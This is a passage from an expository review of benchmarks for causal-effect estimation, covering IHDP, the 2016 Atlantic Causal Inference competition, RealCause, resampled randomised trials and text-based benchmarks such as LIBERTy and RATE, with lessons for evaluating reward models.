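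This is expected from theory. An indirect method has to learn both outcomes well, so its error depends on the harder of the two. A direct method can do better if the effect is simpler than the outcomes. In Hill's formula, the effect is a line minus an exponential, which is no simpler than the outcomes, and both outcomes use the same weighted sum xβ, which suits TARNet's shared summary. In the altered version, the effect is much simpler. Hill didn't design setup B to imitate any particular real outcome, so neither formula is more realistic. The IHDP results are correct for Hill's formula but don't show that TARNet is better in general. Similarly, if the builder simulates preferences using a true reward that is a weighted sum of a few ratings, a reward model that can easily represent such sums has an advantage that may disappear with real raters.

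### The 2016 competition

Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) explain in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* that researchers who propose a method usually compare it with only two or three others, know their own method best, and can choose the simulation and the measure of success. Hill and other researchers tried to remove some of the resulting biases with a data analysis contest at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. One group built the data and other researchers submitted the methods. The organisers could not enter methods of their own, except for a simple linear model as a baseline.

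The covariates came from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, a study that followed pregnant women and their children from 1959 to 1974. The organisers imagined a study of how birth weight affects a child's IQ, and picked 58 covariates that a researcher might adjust for, using the 4,802 complete records. Unlike Hill in the IHDP benchmark, they simulated the treatment as well as the outcome, which let them control how the two were related. For each simulation, they drew random formulas for both, built from linear terms, powers, steps, exponentials and products of covariates.

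They announced six properties that would vary:

1. how non-linear the formulas were
2. the share of units treated, about 35% or 65%
3. overlap, which they reduced by barring units with certain extreme combinations of covariates from treatment
4. alignment, which determines how many terms the treatment and outcome formulas share
5. how much the effect varied between units
6. the size of the average effect, which had no setting of its own and varied as a result of the others.

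The organisers kept 77 of the 216 possible combinations, leaving out trivial and redundant ones, and generated 100 datasets from each, 7,700 in all. Contestants had to estimate the average effect on the treated units, with a 95% interval. Ignorability held throughout, and every treated unit had comparable untreated ones. Contestants could either write a program without seeing the data and submit it to run on all 7,700 datasets, or analyse 20 of the datasets by hand.

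Fifteen of the entries were programs. Four did clearly better than the rest:

- BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which predicts the outcome with a sum of many small decision trees
- a weighted combination of several models, called Super Learner, with a statistical correction known as targeted maximum likelihood
- calCause, which chooses between a random forest and a smooth curve-fitting method
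- another combination of models, built with the h2o software.

The margins were small. Most entries had an average bias and a root mean squared error of about 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome or less, while the median true effect was 0.68. Among the winners, BART's 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time, and Super Learner's about 83%. After the contest, the organisers combined BART with the targeted correction, which brought the rate close to 95% but made the intervals about 50% longer. However, they designed this combination after seeing the results and tested it on the same datasets.

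Dorie and colleagues also analysed what affected the size of the bias, measured on a logarithmic scale. Average differences between methods accounted for 37% of the variation, differences between the 77 settings for 5%, and some methods being better suited to some settings for only 4%. More than half was variation between datasets with the same settings, which they could barely explain. The most important feature of a method was whether it modelled the outcome flexibly. Doing so lowered the logarithm of the bias by about 2, which cuts the bias to roughly a seventh if the logarithm is natural.

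These figures appear to conflict with the reversal on IHDP, where results depended on the match between method and formula. One reason is that the contest scored a single average effect for each dataset, not the effects at individual covariate values. Another is that the 77 settings share features that the six properties don't cover. Curth and van der Schaar found that the simulation splits each of the 27 count variables into two categories before using it in the formulas. A decision tree can represent such a split easily, but a neural network given the original counts has to approximate a sudden jump. When they supplied the split variables instead, the networks' errors fell substantially and the forests' errors did not change. They didn't test BART, but it also consists of trees and may have benefited in the same way.

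The mix of settings also affects which methods score well. Only two of the 77 settings have a constant effect, while 32 have low variation in effects and 43 have high variation. Curth and van der Schaar compared three settings that differed only in how much the effect varied. Direct methods did better when the effect was constant, and indirect methods generally did better when it varied a lot. An average over the whole collection will therefore tend to favour indirect methods. Having different people build the test and compete in it prevents contestants from designing it around their own methods, but the builders can still favour some methods by accident.

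### Alignment and the amount of confounding

A covariate biases a comparison between treated and untreated units only if it affects both the treatment and the outcome. In the 2016 simulations, alignment was the probability that the builder copied a term from the treatment formula into the outcome formula. That probability was about 25% in the low setting and 75% in the high one, and one or two settings had no alignment.

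A simplified case shows how alignment controls the confounding. Suppose ten independent, equally weighted terms determine who receives treatment, and the outcome is also a sum of ten such terms. On average, treated units will be higher than untreated ones by the same amount, g, on each of the ten treatment terms. If the outcome shares q of those terms, treated units' outcomes will be q × g higher on average even when the treatment does nothing. Terms that appear in only one formula add nothing to this false effect. The false effect is on average three times as large at 75% alignment as at 25%, although treatment and outcome are each equally predictable in both cases.

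Confounding depends on which terms the treatment and outcome formulas share, not just which variables. Dorie and colleagues give the example of age. If treatment depends linearly on age, but the outcome depends on both age and age squared, adjusting for age is enough to remove the bias. If age squared appears in both formulas, the analyst has to adjust for it as well.

Low alignment and non-linear outcomes were among the conditions under which the contest's methods did worst, so more confounding did not make the task harder. The organisers' explanation is that when only a few of the 58 covariates are true confounders, a method may put too much weight on variables that predict only the treatment or only the outcome. They also measured alignment in the finished data, as the correlation between the outcome and the log-odds of treatment. Its absolute value ranged from almost 0 to 0.94, with a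 median of 0.29, so the "low" and "high" settings covered a wide range in practice.

For a reward-model benchmark, the equivalent question is how many causes of length also affect quality. In the effort example, effort raised both. If the builder had used effort to set length and something unrelated to set quality, length would have varied just as much, but there would have been no confounding. A benchmark therefore needs to report how much the two sets of causes overlap, as well as how strong each set is.

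### Fitting the simulator to real data

Neal, Huang and Raghupathi (2020), in *RealCause*, replace the invented formulas with ones learned from data. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a real dataset with covariates, a treatment and an outcome, and assume that the covariates include every confounder.
2. Train a neural network to turn the covariates into a set of shared features. From these, a second network predicts the probability of treatment, a third the distribution of outcomes with treatment, and a fourth the distribution of outcomes without it.
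3. To create a new dataset, draw covariates from the real records, then draw a treatment and an outcome from the trained networks.
4. To find the true effect for any unit, compare the average outcomes that the third and fourth networks give for its covariates.

The outcome networks are separate because a single network with the treatment as another input tended to ignore it and underestimate its effect. This structure comes from TARNet. Curth and van der Schaar expect benchmarks of this type to favour the methods most similar to the generator, so a win for TARNet on RealCause data would be hard to interpret.

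Three settings adjust the fitted model. The first reduces overlap by moving each unit's probability of treatment towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. At the halfway setting, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.85 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.1. The second moves each unit's effect towards the average, so at the halfway setting a unit with an effect of 10 in a population averaging 4 has an effect of 7. The third sets the average effect to a chosen value s by multiplying both potential outcomes by s and dividing by the original average effect. As written, this formula only changes the unit of measurement. The noise scales with the effect, so a larger s does not make the effect easier to detect.

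Neal and colleagues assessed the realism of generated data by checking whether statistical tests could distinguish it from real data. On eight datasets, nearly all the tests found no difference. For IHDP this is weak evidence, because the same tests also failed to reject a crude linear model. The dataset is small, and a linear model fits it reasonably well.

They used RealCause with three real datasets to test whether prediction error is a good guide to causal error, comparing more than 1,500 estimators. When they varied the settings of a single type of outcome model, the version that predicted better estimated effects at least as well in a median of 82% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and measure. The relationship was much weaker between different types of model on two of the three datasets. The positive result also depends on the covariates including every confounder, a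 condition that fails for a reward model that observes quality only through a noisy proxy, as in the effort example.

### The rerun of RealCause

Because Hill's formulas give IHDP a known effect, Neal and colleagues could check how well RealCause reproduced it. The true average effect was 4.02 and the fitted model's was 4.19, an error of 0.17. The error in the effect at individual covariate values was much larger, typically 51.5, which they attributed to having only 374 children in the training sample.

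Poinsot and colleagues reproduced the 0.17, then varied the random seed used in training the networks and the realisation, meaning which of the 100 IHDP datasets the networks were trained on. The original result had held both fixed.

| What varied | Error in the average effect (mean ± standard deviation) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the published result) | 0.17 | – |
| 20 seeds, one realisation | 0.38 ± 0.39 | 1.77 |
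| 100 realisations, one seed | 0.95 ± 1.36 | 9.45 |

They also trained on every realisation with all 20 seeds. The worst realisation had a mean error of 6.2, for a true effect of −0.6. As with the IHDP scores, a minority of realisations accounts for much of the average error. In their full results, about half the realisations have a mean error below 0.5, and 19 have one above 1. None has one as low as 0.17, so the published figure was lucky even for an easier realisation.

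Selecting the more realistic fits did not help. For each realisation, Poinsot and colleagues compared all 20 trained models with those that passed RealCause's realism checks. The errors differed significantly in only one of 100 realisations, fewer than the five or so expected by chance at their threshold. The checks compare generated data only with observed data, which need not determine the effect of an intervention. Thin overlap probably makes this worse on IHDP, because some untreated children have no treated counterparts and the network has to extrapolate the intervention's effect on them.

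The true effect in a dataset generated by RealCause is still known exactly, because it is the effect in the fitted model. The error measures how far that model differs from the data it is meant to imitate. A researcher can therefore use RealCause to score methods, but cannot assume that the ranking would hold on the original dataset. Poinsot and colleagues warn that the ranking can also change with the seed or the realisation, and may favour methods whose errors resemble the generator's.

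RealCause learns one distribution for the outcome with treatment and another for the outcome without it, but no real dataset shows how the two outcomes vary together in one unit. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, stress that even a randomised experiment cannot reveal this, and they consider independence implausible. The relationship a benchmark assumes between the outcomes matters whenever it scores effects on individual units. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 among units with the same covariates, the effects have a standard deviation of 1.41 when the outcomes are independent and 0.63 when their correlation is 0.8, although the average effect is the same in both cases.

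### An AI agent enters the 2016 competition

Ten years after the contest, two of its organisers and two colleagues used it to test ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026, *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*). They gave the model the instructions that the human contestants had received, generated 20 independent programs and ran each on all 7,700 datasets. Repeating the task let them measure how much the model's work varied, and the known effects let them measure the size of its mistakes as well as their number.

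Three programs did not run because of coding errors. Five ran but produced useless estimates, with root mean squared errors from 3 to 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. Eight had errors similar to those of the middle-ranking human entries, but their intervals contained the true effect less often than most of the experts' intervals did. None of the programs matched the best entries of 2016.

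The eight competitive programs differed from the rest mainly in how much code the model wrote itself. They called an existing package for causal forests, while most of the others tried to implement a weighting method from scratch, in which each unit counts in inverse proportion to its probability of receiving the treatment it got. Mistakes in the weights can inflate an estimate without limit, and all five disastrous programs were of this type. A contestant who tried the code on made-up data would probably have noticed the crashes and the absurd estimates, so the test is better evidence about single unchecked attempts than about what the model could do with a chance to revise.

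Perrett and colleagues chose this contest partly because of contamination, the risk that a model has seen a benchmark's answers in its training data. Contestants had a reason to keep their programs private and the organisers never released them, so the model probably couldn't copy a winning entry. However, the organisers did publish the code that generates the datasets and their true effects, along with a paper that names the best methods, and the model's instructions included the contest's title. None of the model's 20 programs used BART, which suggests that it did not draw on the published results, but a model that recalled or looked up those results would have a considerable advantage.

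Codex 5.2 was the most advanced model available to the researchers when they ran the test. It is now about a year old, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so its scores are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform.

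## Randomised experiments resampled to add confounding

In the benchmarks described so far, a formula or a fitted model generates the outcomes, and the choice of formula can determine which method performs best. A randomised trial provides real outcomes and an unbiased estimate of the average effect. A benchmark builder can add confounding by discarding some participants in a biased way, then test whether a method applied only to the remaining participants still recovers the trial's result.

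### The case for real data and interventions

*The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 111 papers on causal modelling from computer-science conferences and workshops between 2014 and 2018. Of the 91 that reported an evaluation, 74 used synthetic data. Only six tested an algorithm on empirical data and checked its predictions against the results of real interventions, the combination the paper recommends.

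Measures of success can be sorted into three groups. Structural measures count the wrong arrows in a learned graph. Observational measures score predictions on data collected without intervening. Interventional measures compare the predicted result of an intervention with the actual result. A reward model's held-out accuracy is an observational measure.

"The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data" argues for interventional measures because people use causal models to predict what an action will do. Counting the wrong arrows in a causal graph penalises errors about strong and negligible effects equally. In a test on simulated data, this count correlated only weakly with errors in the predicted results of interventions. The paper argues for empirical data because synthetic data tend to share the assumptions of the researcher who designed the algorithm.

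To see whether the data source changes the results, the researchers experimented on three software systems, including a Postgres database. A database can run the same query under every configuration, so they could observe all of a query's potential outcomes. They fitted causal graphs to the measurements, generated synthetic data from the graphs, and tested three discovery algorithms on both the real and the synthetic data. The algorithms ranked similarly on the two kinds of data for web requests but quite differently for the database. Three systems are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers recommend testing on real data as well as synthetic data.

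### Discarding part of a trial

Few systems can be rerun like a database, but randomised trials are plentiful. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2021), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, formalised a procedure that researchers had used occasionally for at least a decade, an early instance being the removal of some treated children from the IHDP trial. It has three steps:

1. Choose one or more covariates that were measured before treatment and correlate with the outcome. Write a function that turns them into a probability of treatment, p.
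2. For each participant, draw a treatment at random, using that participant's p.
3. Keep the participant if the draw matches the treatment they actually received in the trial. Otherwise discard them.

If the trial treated half its participants, each participant stays in the sample with probability 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so the procedure keeps half the data on average, however strong the bias. Gentzel and colleagues prove that the resulting sample is equivalent to a random sample from the ideal dataset, in which the builder knows every potential outcome and chooses which one to reveal.

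Suppose a chatbot developer shows answers to 4,000 experts and 4,000 novices and randomises whether each answer has headings and bullet points. Experts approve 70% of answers and novices 40%, and formatting has no effect on either group. The builder sets p at 0.8 for experts and 0.2 for novices. Formatted answers then stay in the data with probability 0.8 if an expert judged them and 0.2 if a novice did, and plain answers with the reverse probabilities. The expected results are:

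| Sample | Formatted answers (experts / novices) | Approval | Plain answers (experts / novices) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trial | 2,000 / 2,000 | 55% | 2,000 / 2,000 | 55% |
| Kept | 1,600 / 400 | 64% | 400 / 1,600 | 46% |
| Discarded | 400 / 1,600 | 46% | 1,600 / 400 | 64% |

In the kept data, formatting seems to raise approval by 18 percentage points. The difference is zero among experts and zero among novices, so a method that adjusts for expertise gets the right answer. A logistic model that sees only formatting gives it a weight of about 0.74 instead of 0. By withholding the expertise column, the builder can use the same data to test how a method handles a hidden confounder.

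The builder can adjust the bias by changing how strongly expertise predicts formatting. If the builder keeps formatted answers with probability q for experts and 1 − q for novices, and swaps these probabilities for plain answers, the false effect is (2q − 1) × 30 points. It is zero at q = 0.5 and 24 points at q = 0.9. It can never exceed 30 points, because that is the real gap in approval between experts and novices, which resampling doesn't change.

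The discarded participants can serve as a test set, so none of the already halved sample has to be held out. They are biased in the opposite direction, so Gentzel and colleagues reweight them. If a participant had probability s of being kept, the weight is s / (1 − s). A discarded formatted answer judged by an expert gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the 400 such answers count as 1,600, as many as in the kept sample. The weighted set then tests predictions for unseen people under the same confounding as the training data. Without the weights, the confounding in the test set is reversed, and formatting seems to lower approval by 18 points.

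### Seven methods on 37 datasets

Gentzel and colleagues used the procedure in a large comparison. Fifteen of their datasets came from randomised trials on topics such as voter turnout, nicotine and police line-ups. Three came from the software systems, nine from simulators of varying realism, and ten from collections with real covariates and synthetic outcomes, including the 2016 competition. They used one covariate to bias each dataset, except those with synthetic outcomes, which were already confounded.

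The seven methods were propensity-score matching (which pairs treated and untreated people with similar probabilities of treatment), inverse-probability weighting, outcome regression, BART, causal forests, a neural network, and a doubly robust method, which combines a model of treatment with a model of the outcome and works if either model is right. Each method estimated the average effect 30 times on each dataset, using default settings.

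On the trial data, most methods did about equally well, with errors centred near zero. Matching was the most variable. Results were similar on the software systems and the simulators, though they varied less from run to run on the simulators. The methods differed clearly only on the datasets with synthetic outcomes. BART did well on most of them, but both BART and inverse-probability weighting did badly on one.

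Gentzel and colleagues considered two explanations. The invented outcome formulas may be more complicated than real outcomes, in which case the synthetic datasets exaggerate the differences between methods. Or the bias in the trial data may have been too simple, because it depended on a single covariate. They repeated the test with two covariates and found little change. They also pointed out that if complicated treatment assignment were the cause, the methods that model treatment should have done consistently worse on the synthetic datasets, but they didn't.

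Gentzel and colleagues conclude that many modern methods are roughly equivalent on realistic tasks. But these tasks may have been too easy to separate the methods, because they involved only two covariates, compared with the 58 available in the 2016 competition, and almost any sensible method can adjust for two. The amount of confounding also varied between datasets, since it depended on how strongly the chosen covariate affected the outcome. Where that link was weak, there was little bias to correct. A builder can check this by measuring the error of a simple comparison between treated and untreated participants, which Gentzel and colleagues included as a baseline.

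### Rejection sampling

Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) show in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* that when a trial treats more or fewer than half its participants, the 2021 procedure can change the mix of people in the sample, so that even a perfect method gets the wrong answer.

In one of their simulations, the treatment raises the outcome by 3.5 for half the population (group 1) and by 1.5 for the other half (group 0), so the average effect is 2.5. The trial treats 30% of people. The builder's function sets p at 0.82 for group 1 and 0.27 for group 0. The chances of staying in the sample are

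group 1: 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.37

group 0: 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.59.

Group 1 therefore shrinks from 50% of the population to 39% of the sample. The effect within each group is unchanged, but the average effect over the sample is now 2.27. A method that adjusted perfectly would estimate 2.27, which the benchmark would score as an error. If the effect were the same in both groups, as in the formatting example, the change in mix would not affect the average.

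Keith and colleagues prove that, without further constraints, the data from the older procedure do not identify the trial's average effect. Their remedy is a standard statistical technique called rejection sampling. The builder specifies the probability of each treatment t for people with covariates c, written P*(t | c), which must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If P(t) is the share of the trial that received t, a participant stays with probability

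P*(t | c) / (M × P(t)),

where M is the largest value that P*(t | c) / P(t) takes, so that no probability exceeds 1. Averaged over the two treatments, the chance of staying is 1/M for every value of c. The mix of people therefore stays the same, as does the distribution of outcomes for each treatment and covariate value. Only the link between covariates and treatment changes. In the resulting data, adjusting for the covariates identifies the trial's average effect.

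Keith and colleagues compared the two samplers on simulated trials, using an estimator with the correct adjustment formula, so any substantial error came from the sampler.

| Simulated trial | True effect | Error, 2021 procedure | Error, rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One covariate, 30% treated | 2.48 | 0.222 | 0.009 |
| One covariate, 50% treated | 2.49 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Five covariates, 30% treated | −0.26 | 0.252 | 0.012 |

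The errors are averages over 1,000 repetitions. In the two unbalanced trials, none of the older procedure's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, while 97% and 98% of those from rejection sampling did. In the balanced trial the two procedures did about equally well, as expected from the arithmetic.

Rejection sampling keeps 1/M of the data, where M depends on the trial and the chosen bias. In the formatting example, M is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so the sampler would keep 5,000 of the 8,000 judgements. This is more than the older procedure keeps, and the false effect is the same 18 points. In the simulation with one covariate and 30% treated, M is about 2.7, so the sampler keeps only 37% of the data.

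### A demonstration with 70,000 observations

Keith and colleagues argue that trials with only one or two useful covariates make poor benchmarks, because simple methods already handle them. They therefore released data from a trial with 69,675 observations from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. The site randomised the order of two buttons on each paper's page and recorded whether the visitor clicked the "enhanced reader" button. Putting that button first raised its click rate by 11.3 percentage points.

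They used the paper's field of study as the confounder and restricted the data to physics and medicine, which had different click rates. This left 4,379 observations and a true effect of 9.6 points. They set the probability of treatment to 0.85 in one field and 0.15 in the other. The methods under test were given only the words of the title and abstract, not the field. Those words predict the field almost perfectly, so the text served as a measured confounder with up to 2,000 dimensions.

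Over 100 random samples, ignoring the confounding gave an average error of 21% of the true effect, and adjusting for the actual field reduced this to 12%. A doubly robust method built on decision trees did about as well. Some adjustments were much worse than none. Estimating the effect from linear models of the outcome gave an average error of 146%, compared with 24% for tree-based models, although both predicted unseen clicks about equally well. Clicks were rare, and the smaller field had only 34.

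The remaining 12% is mostly sampling noise, which limits what the benchmark can show. Keith and colleagues recommend comparing the bias the sampler added with the error that remains after adjusting for the true confounder. If the remaining error is larger, the sample is no use for ranking methods. Their second example, on engineering and business papers, nearly fails this check, because the average error was 14% with or without adjustment for the true field.

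### Limits of a resampled trial

Like any randomised experiment, a resampled trial gives average effects but not individual ones, so *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes resampling as suitable only for effects on populations. A large trial can also give averages for subgroups. If a method predicts outcomes under a given treatment, a benchmark builder can score its predictions on people who received that treatment.

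The known average is itself an estimate. With 4,000 formatted and 4,000 plain answers, the difference in approval has a standard error of about 1.1 points. In the kept half, the standard error after adjusting for expertise is about 1.9 points. An error of two points would therefore be weak evidence about a method's quality. The trial must also be sound. If dissatisfied participants drop out of one group more than the other, its result is biased before any resampling. Participants who ignore their assigned treatment are less of a problem, because the benchmark can use the effect of assignment.

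The outcomes are real, but the builder still chooses the confounding. Both samplers require only one function, so the builder makes far fewer choices than in a simulation, but that function can use only recorded covariates. Builders also differ in the kind of bias they add. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) uses three trials and selectively keeps treated people with high outcomes and untreated people with low ones. This selects on the outcome itself, so adjusting for a common cause of treatment and outcome may not remove the bias.

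A trial can also be used to check for false alarms. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how much each covariate contributes to confounding and tests it on the ACTG medical trial. When the trial's treatments and outcomes were altered to make certain covariates confounders, the method gave those covariates the highest scores. On the original randomised data, it gave every covariate a score near zero. A detector of spurious features in preference data could be tested in the same two ways.

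Finally, researchers run trials where they can easily randomise the treatment and measure the outcome, often because they expect an effect, so the trials may not resemble ordinary data. Gentzel and colleagues reply that only the relative performance of the methods needs to carry over to other settings, not the effect itself. This requirement is weaker, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

### Trials paired with separate observational data

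In an older design, researchers don't control the selection. They take a trial's result as the ground truth and try to reproduce it from observational data. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a job-training programme for people with very poor employment prospects, replacing the trial's control group with people from two national surveys. The trial showed that training raised men's annual earnings by $886, but the estimates that used survey respondents varied widely and were often large and negative.

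In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results with newer methods on a subset of the men, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794. Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024). With controls from the larger survey, a simple comparison gave −$8,497, while modern methods all gave positive estimates, several close to $1,794. After the researchers removed people without comparable counterparts, the methods agreed even more closely with one another and with the trial.

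They then ran a placebo test, estimating the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect is zero, but every method gave a large negative estimate. This doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong, since those also adjust for 1975 earnings, but it doesn't support the ignorability assumption behind them. Modern methods failed to reproduce the trial's result with controls from the other survey or with LaLonde's original sample of men. Imbens and Xu warn that one favourable dataset may have given researchers false confidence. Even in that dataset, where the average effect matched the trial's, estimates for men with different characteristics were far off, ranging from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial.

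*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) made the comparison for 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. It compared users who saw an advertisement with eligible users who didn't, and adjusted for more than 5,000 user features. The figures below are the median percentage increases in each action due to the advertisement.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
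|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning uses flexible models to remove the predictable part of both treatment and outcome before relating the two. It did better than matching but still overestimated the effects severalfold. Gordon and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data, because Facebook chooses advertisements through rapid auctions and does not store all the information that determines who wins. In a resampled trial, by contrast, the builder knows which covariates determined selection and usually gives them to the methods. The good results on the 15 resampled trials therefore show that methods can adjust for recorded confounders, but they do not show that ordinary records contain the confounders needed.

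The two halves of a paired study may differ in more than confounding. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs of a medical trial and an observational study designed to imitate it. The correlation between their estimated effects was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs with the most similar designs. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 such pairs and found that three design differences could account for most of the disagreement beyond chance: treatment that began in hospital, where insurance records miss it; trials that made patients stop an existing medicine; and drugs that act slowly, which patients in ordinary care may abandon too soon. The analysis was exploratory and the sample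 small, but it shows why a gap between paired studies can reflect design differences as well as a method's error. In a resampled trial, both estimates come from the same participants, treatments and outcome measurements, so these differences cannot arise.

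## Texts in which one attribute is controlled

In the formatting example, a program could add or remove headings and bullet points without changing the words. Most attributes that matter to a reward model are harder to isolate. A warmer answer usually also differs in wording and length, and perhaps in facts. Simply comparing texts that have an attribute with texts that lack it therefore gives a badly biased estimate of the attribute's effect, as Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*.

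Benchmark builders can control a text's attributes either by generating the text from a causal graph whose values they have set or by having a language model rewrite existing text with one attribute changed.

### Text that reveals a hidden confounder

*Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2021) presents a framework of the first kind. Its example is a study of whether vitamin D deficiency causes preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Age and socioeconomic status affect both. The records give the patient's age, but the only evidence of her socioeconomic status is the doctor's notes, a noisy proxy.

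Two settings control how strongly status affects the wording. Each status has its own ranking of the vocabulary, and τ determines how far the two rankings differ, from identical at 0 to exactly reversed at 1. The other setting, δ, determines how much the ranking matters. The framework multiplies the probability that a language model gives each word by

rank^(−δ/(1−δ))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. At δ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so a word that ranks first for one status and tenth for the other gets ten times the boost in notes about the first group. If either setting is 0, the notes contain no information about status.

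The researchers applied this to three generators: a toy vocabulary of 16 words, a topic model that ignores word order, and a compressed version of the language model GPT-2. Strong settings damage the text. When the researchers made GPT-2 favour "her", "magic" and "ability", a fluent phrase about a film role eventually became "her ability one ability her magic ability her magic".

In every dataset the treatment raised the probability of the outcome by 0.10, but an analysis that ignored status would show a decrease of 0.10, an error of 0.20. The researchers compared four estimators. One matches patients whose notes cover similar topics. Two others use the notes to predict treatment; one matches patients on that prediction and the other weights them by it. The fourth trains a classifier on notes labelled with the patient's true status and corrects for the classifier's known error rate.

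| Average error | Toy text, strong link | GPT-2 text, weak link | GPT-2 text, strong link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on topics | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Matching on predicted treatment | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Weighting by predicted treatment | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Classifier with error correction | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

All four methods worked on the toy text, but only the classifier came close to the truth on GPT-2's sentences. It had records labelled with status, which the others lacked. If those records also include treatment and outcome, the researchers could ignore the notes and adjust for status directly. With 200 or more such records, that did about as well as the classifier on average.

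Predicting treatment more accurately from GPT-2's text did not reduce the error of the two methods that relied on these predictions. The correlation between accuracy and error was 0.11 for matching and 0.01 for weighting.

The framework cannot yet generate an outcome that depends on the text, so it would need extending before it could simulate a reward.

### LIBERTy

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, put the text between the causal variables and a model that reads it. Their benchmark tests explanation methods, which estimate how much a concept such as gender or work experience influences a model's prediction. They produce each pair of texts in four steps:

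1. Write a structural causal model of the concepts and sample their values.
2. Sample a persona, which supplies background facts about the writer or speaker, and a template, which supplies the structure of the text.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text from the concept values, persona and template. It uses deterministic decoding, so the same inputs should always give the same text.
4. Change one concept, keep the noise, persona and template, recompute every concept that depends on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

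With random decoding, the second text could differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the change. Deterministic decoding avoids this, and the personas and templates provide the variety it removes.

The datasets are

- 1,317 pairs of interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse has experienced verbal, physical or no violence at work
- 932 pairs of medical forum posts, from which it predicts a disease
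- 998 pairs of personal statements, from which it rates a job applicant.

In the first dataset, a nurse's department is a number from 0 to 3, obtained by rounding 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise. For a man (gender 1) with race code 0 and a noise value of 0.7, the sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. Changing the nurse to a woman (gender 0) lowers the sum to 1.1, which rounds to 1, intensive care. Comparing the two texts therefore measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department. To test whether a model responds to gender itself, a builder would have to hold the department fixed. The same choice arises with completeness and length, since a more complete answer is normally longer.

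Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They fine-tuned three of the models on the generated data and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without this fine-tuning. The table shows each method's error in estimating effects on individual texts (0 is perfect) and how often it correctly ordered two changes by their effect (1 is perfect).

| Method | Error, all models | Correct order, all models | Error, DeBERTa | Error, GPT-4o |
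|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching texts with an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching texts on their predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching texts with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Having a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The winning method's encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same outcome, which probably explains part of the method's low error on DeBERTa. Its lead on GPT-4o is small.

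The last row reverses an earlier result from CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews in which people wrote the counterfactuals by editing. There, language-model edits did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that methods score well on CEBaB by editing as people do, and on LIBERTy by following the causal model. But the matching methods also choose from texts that the same generator wrote, while the editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, has to predict how a change would propagate. The main comparison also used an editing prompt with an error 0.03 higher than that of the best prompt in the researchers' trial, though this difference is too small to explain the result.

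The pairs can also test a model directly, which is closer to the purpose of a reward-model benchmark. In the nurse data, changing gender should shift the predicted probabilities by a total of 1.27. The shift was 1.31 for a fine-tuned Qwen model, 1.19 for DeBERTa and 0.74 for T5, so even models trained on data from a known process did not all learn the right effect. GPT-4o's predictions shifted by only 0.59, perhaps because its developers trained it not to respond to demographic details.

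### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing answers to estimate the average difference in reward between two versions of an answer that differ in only one attribute. Such pairs do not exist ready-made, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls generating them intractable, so both papers approximate them with a language model's rewrites.

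But the rewriter changes other things too. One film review in Reber and colleagues' data begins with a vowel and is full of typing errors. A reward model scores it −7.6. When GPT-4o is asked to make the review begin with a consonant, it also corrects the spelling, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. If GPT-4o then rewrites its own version to begin with a vowel again, the spelling stays correct and the score stays at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

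RATE applies this idea to a whole dataset:

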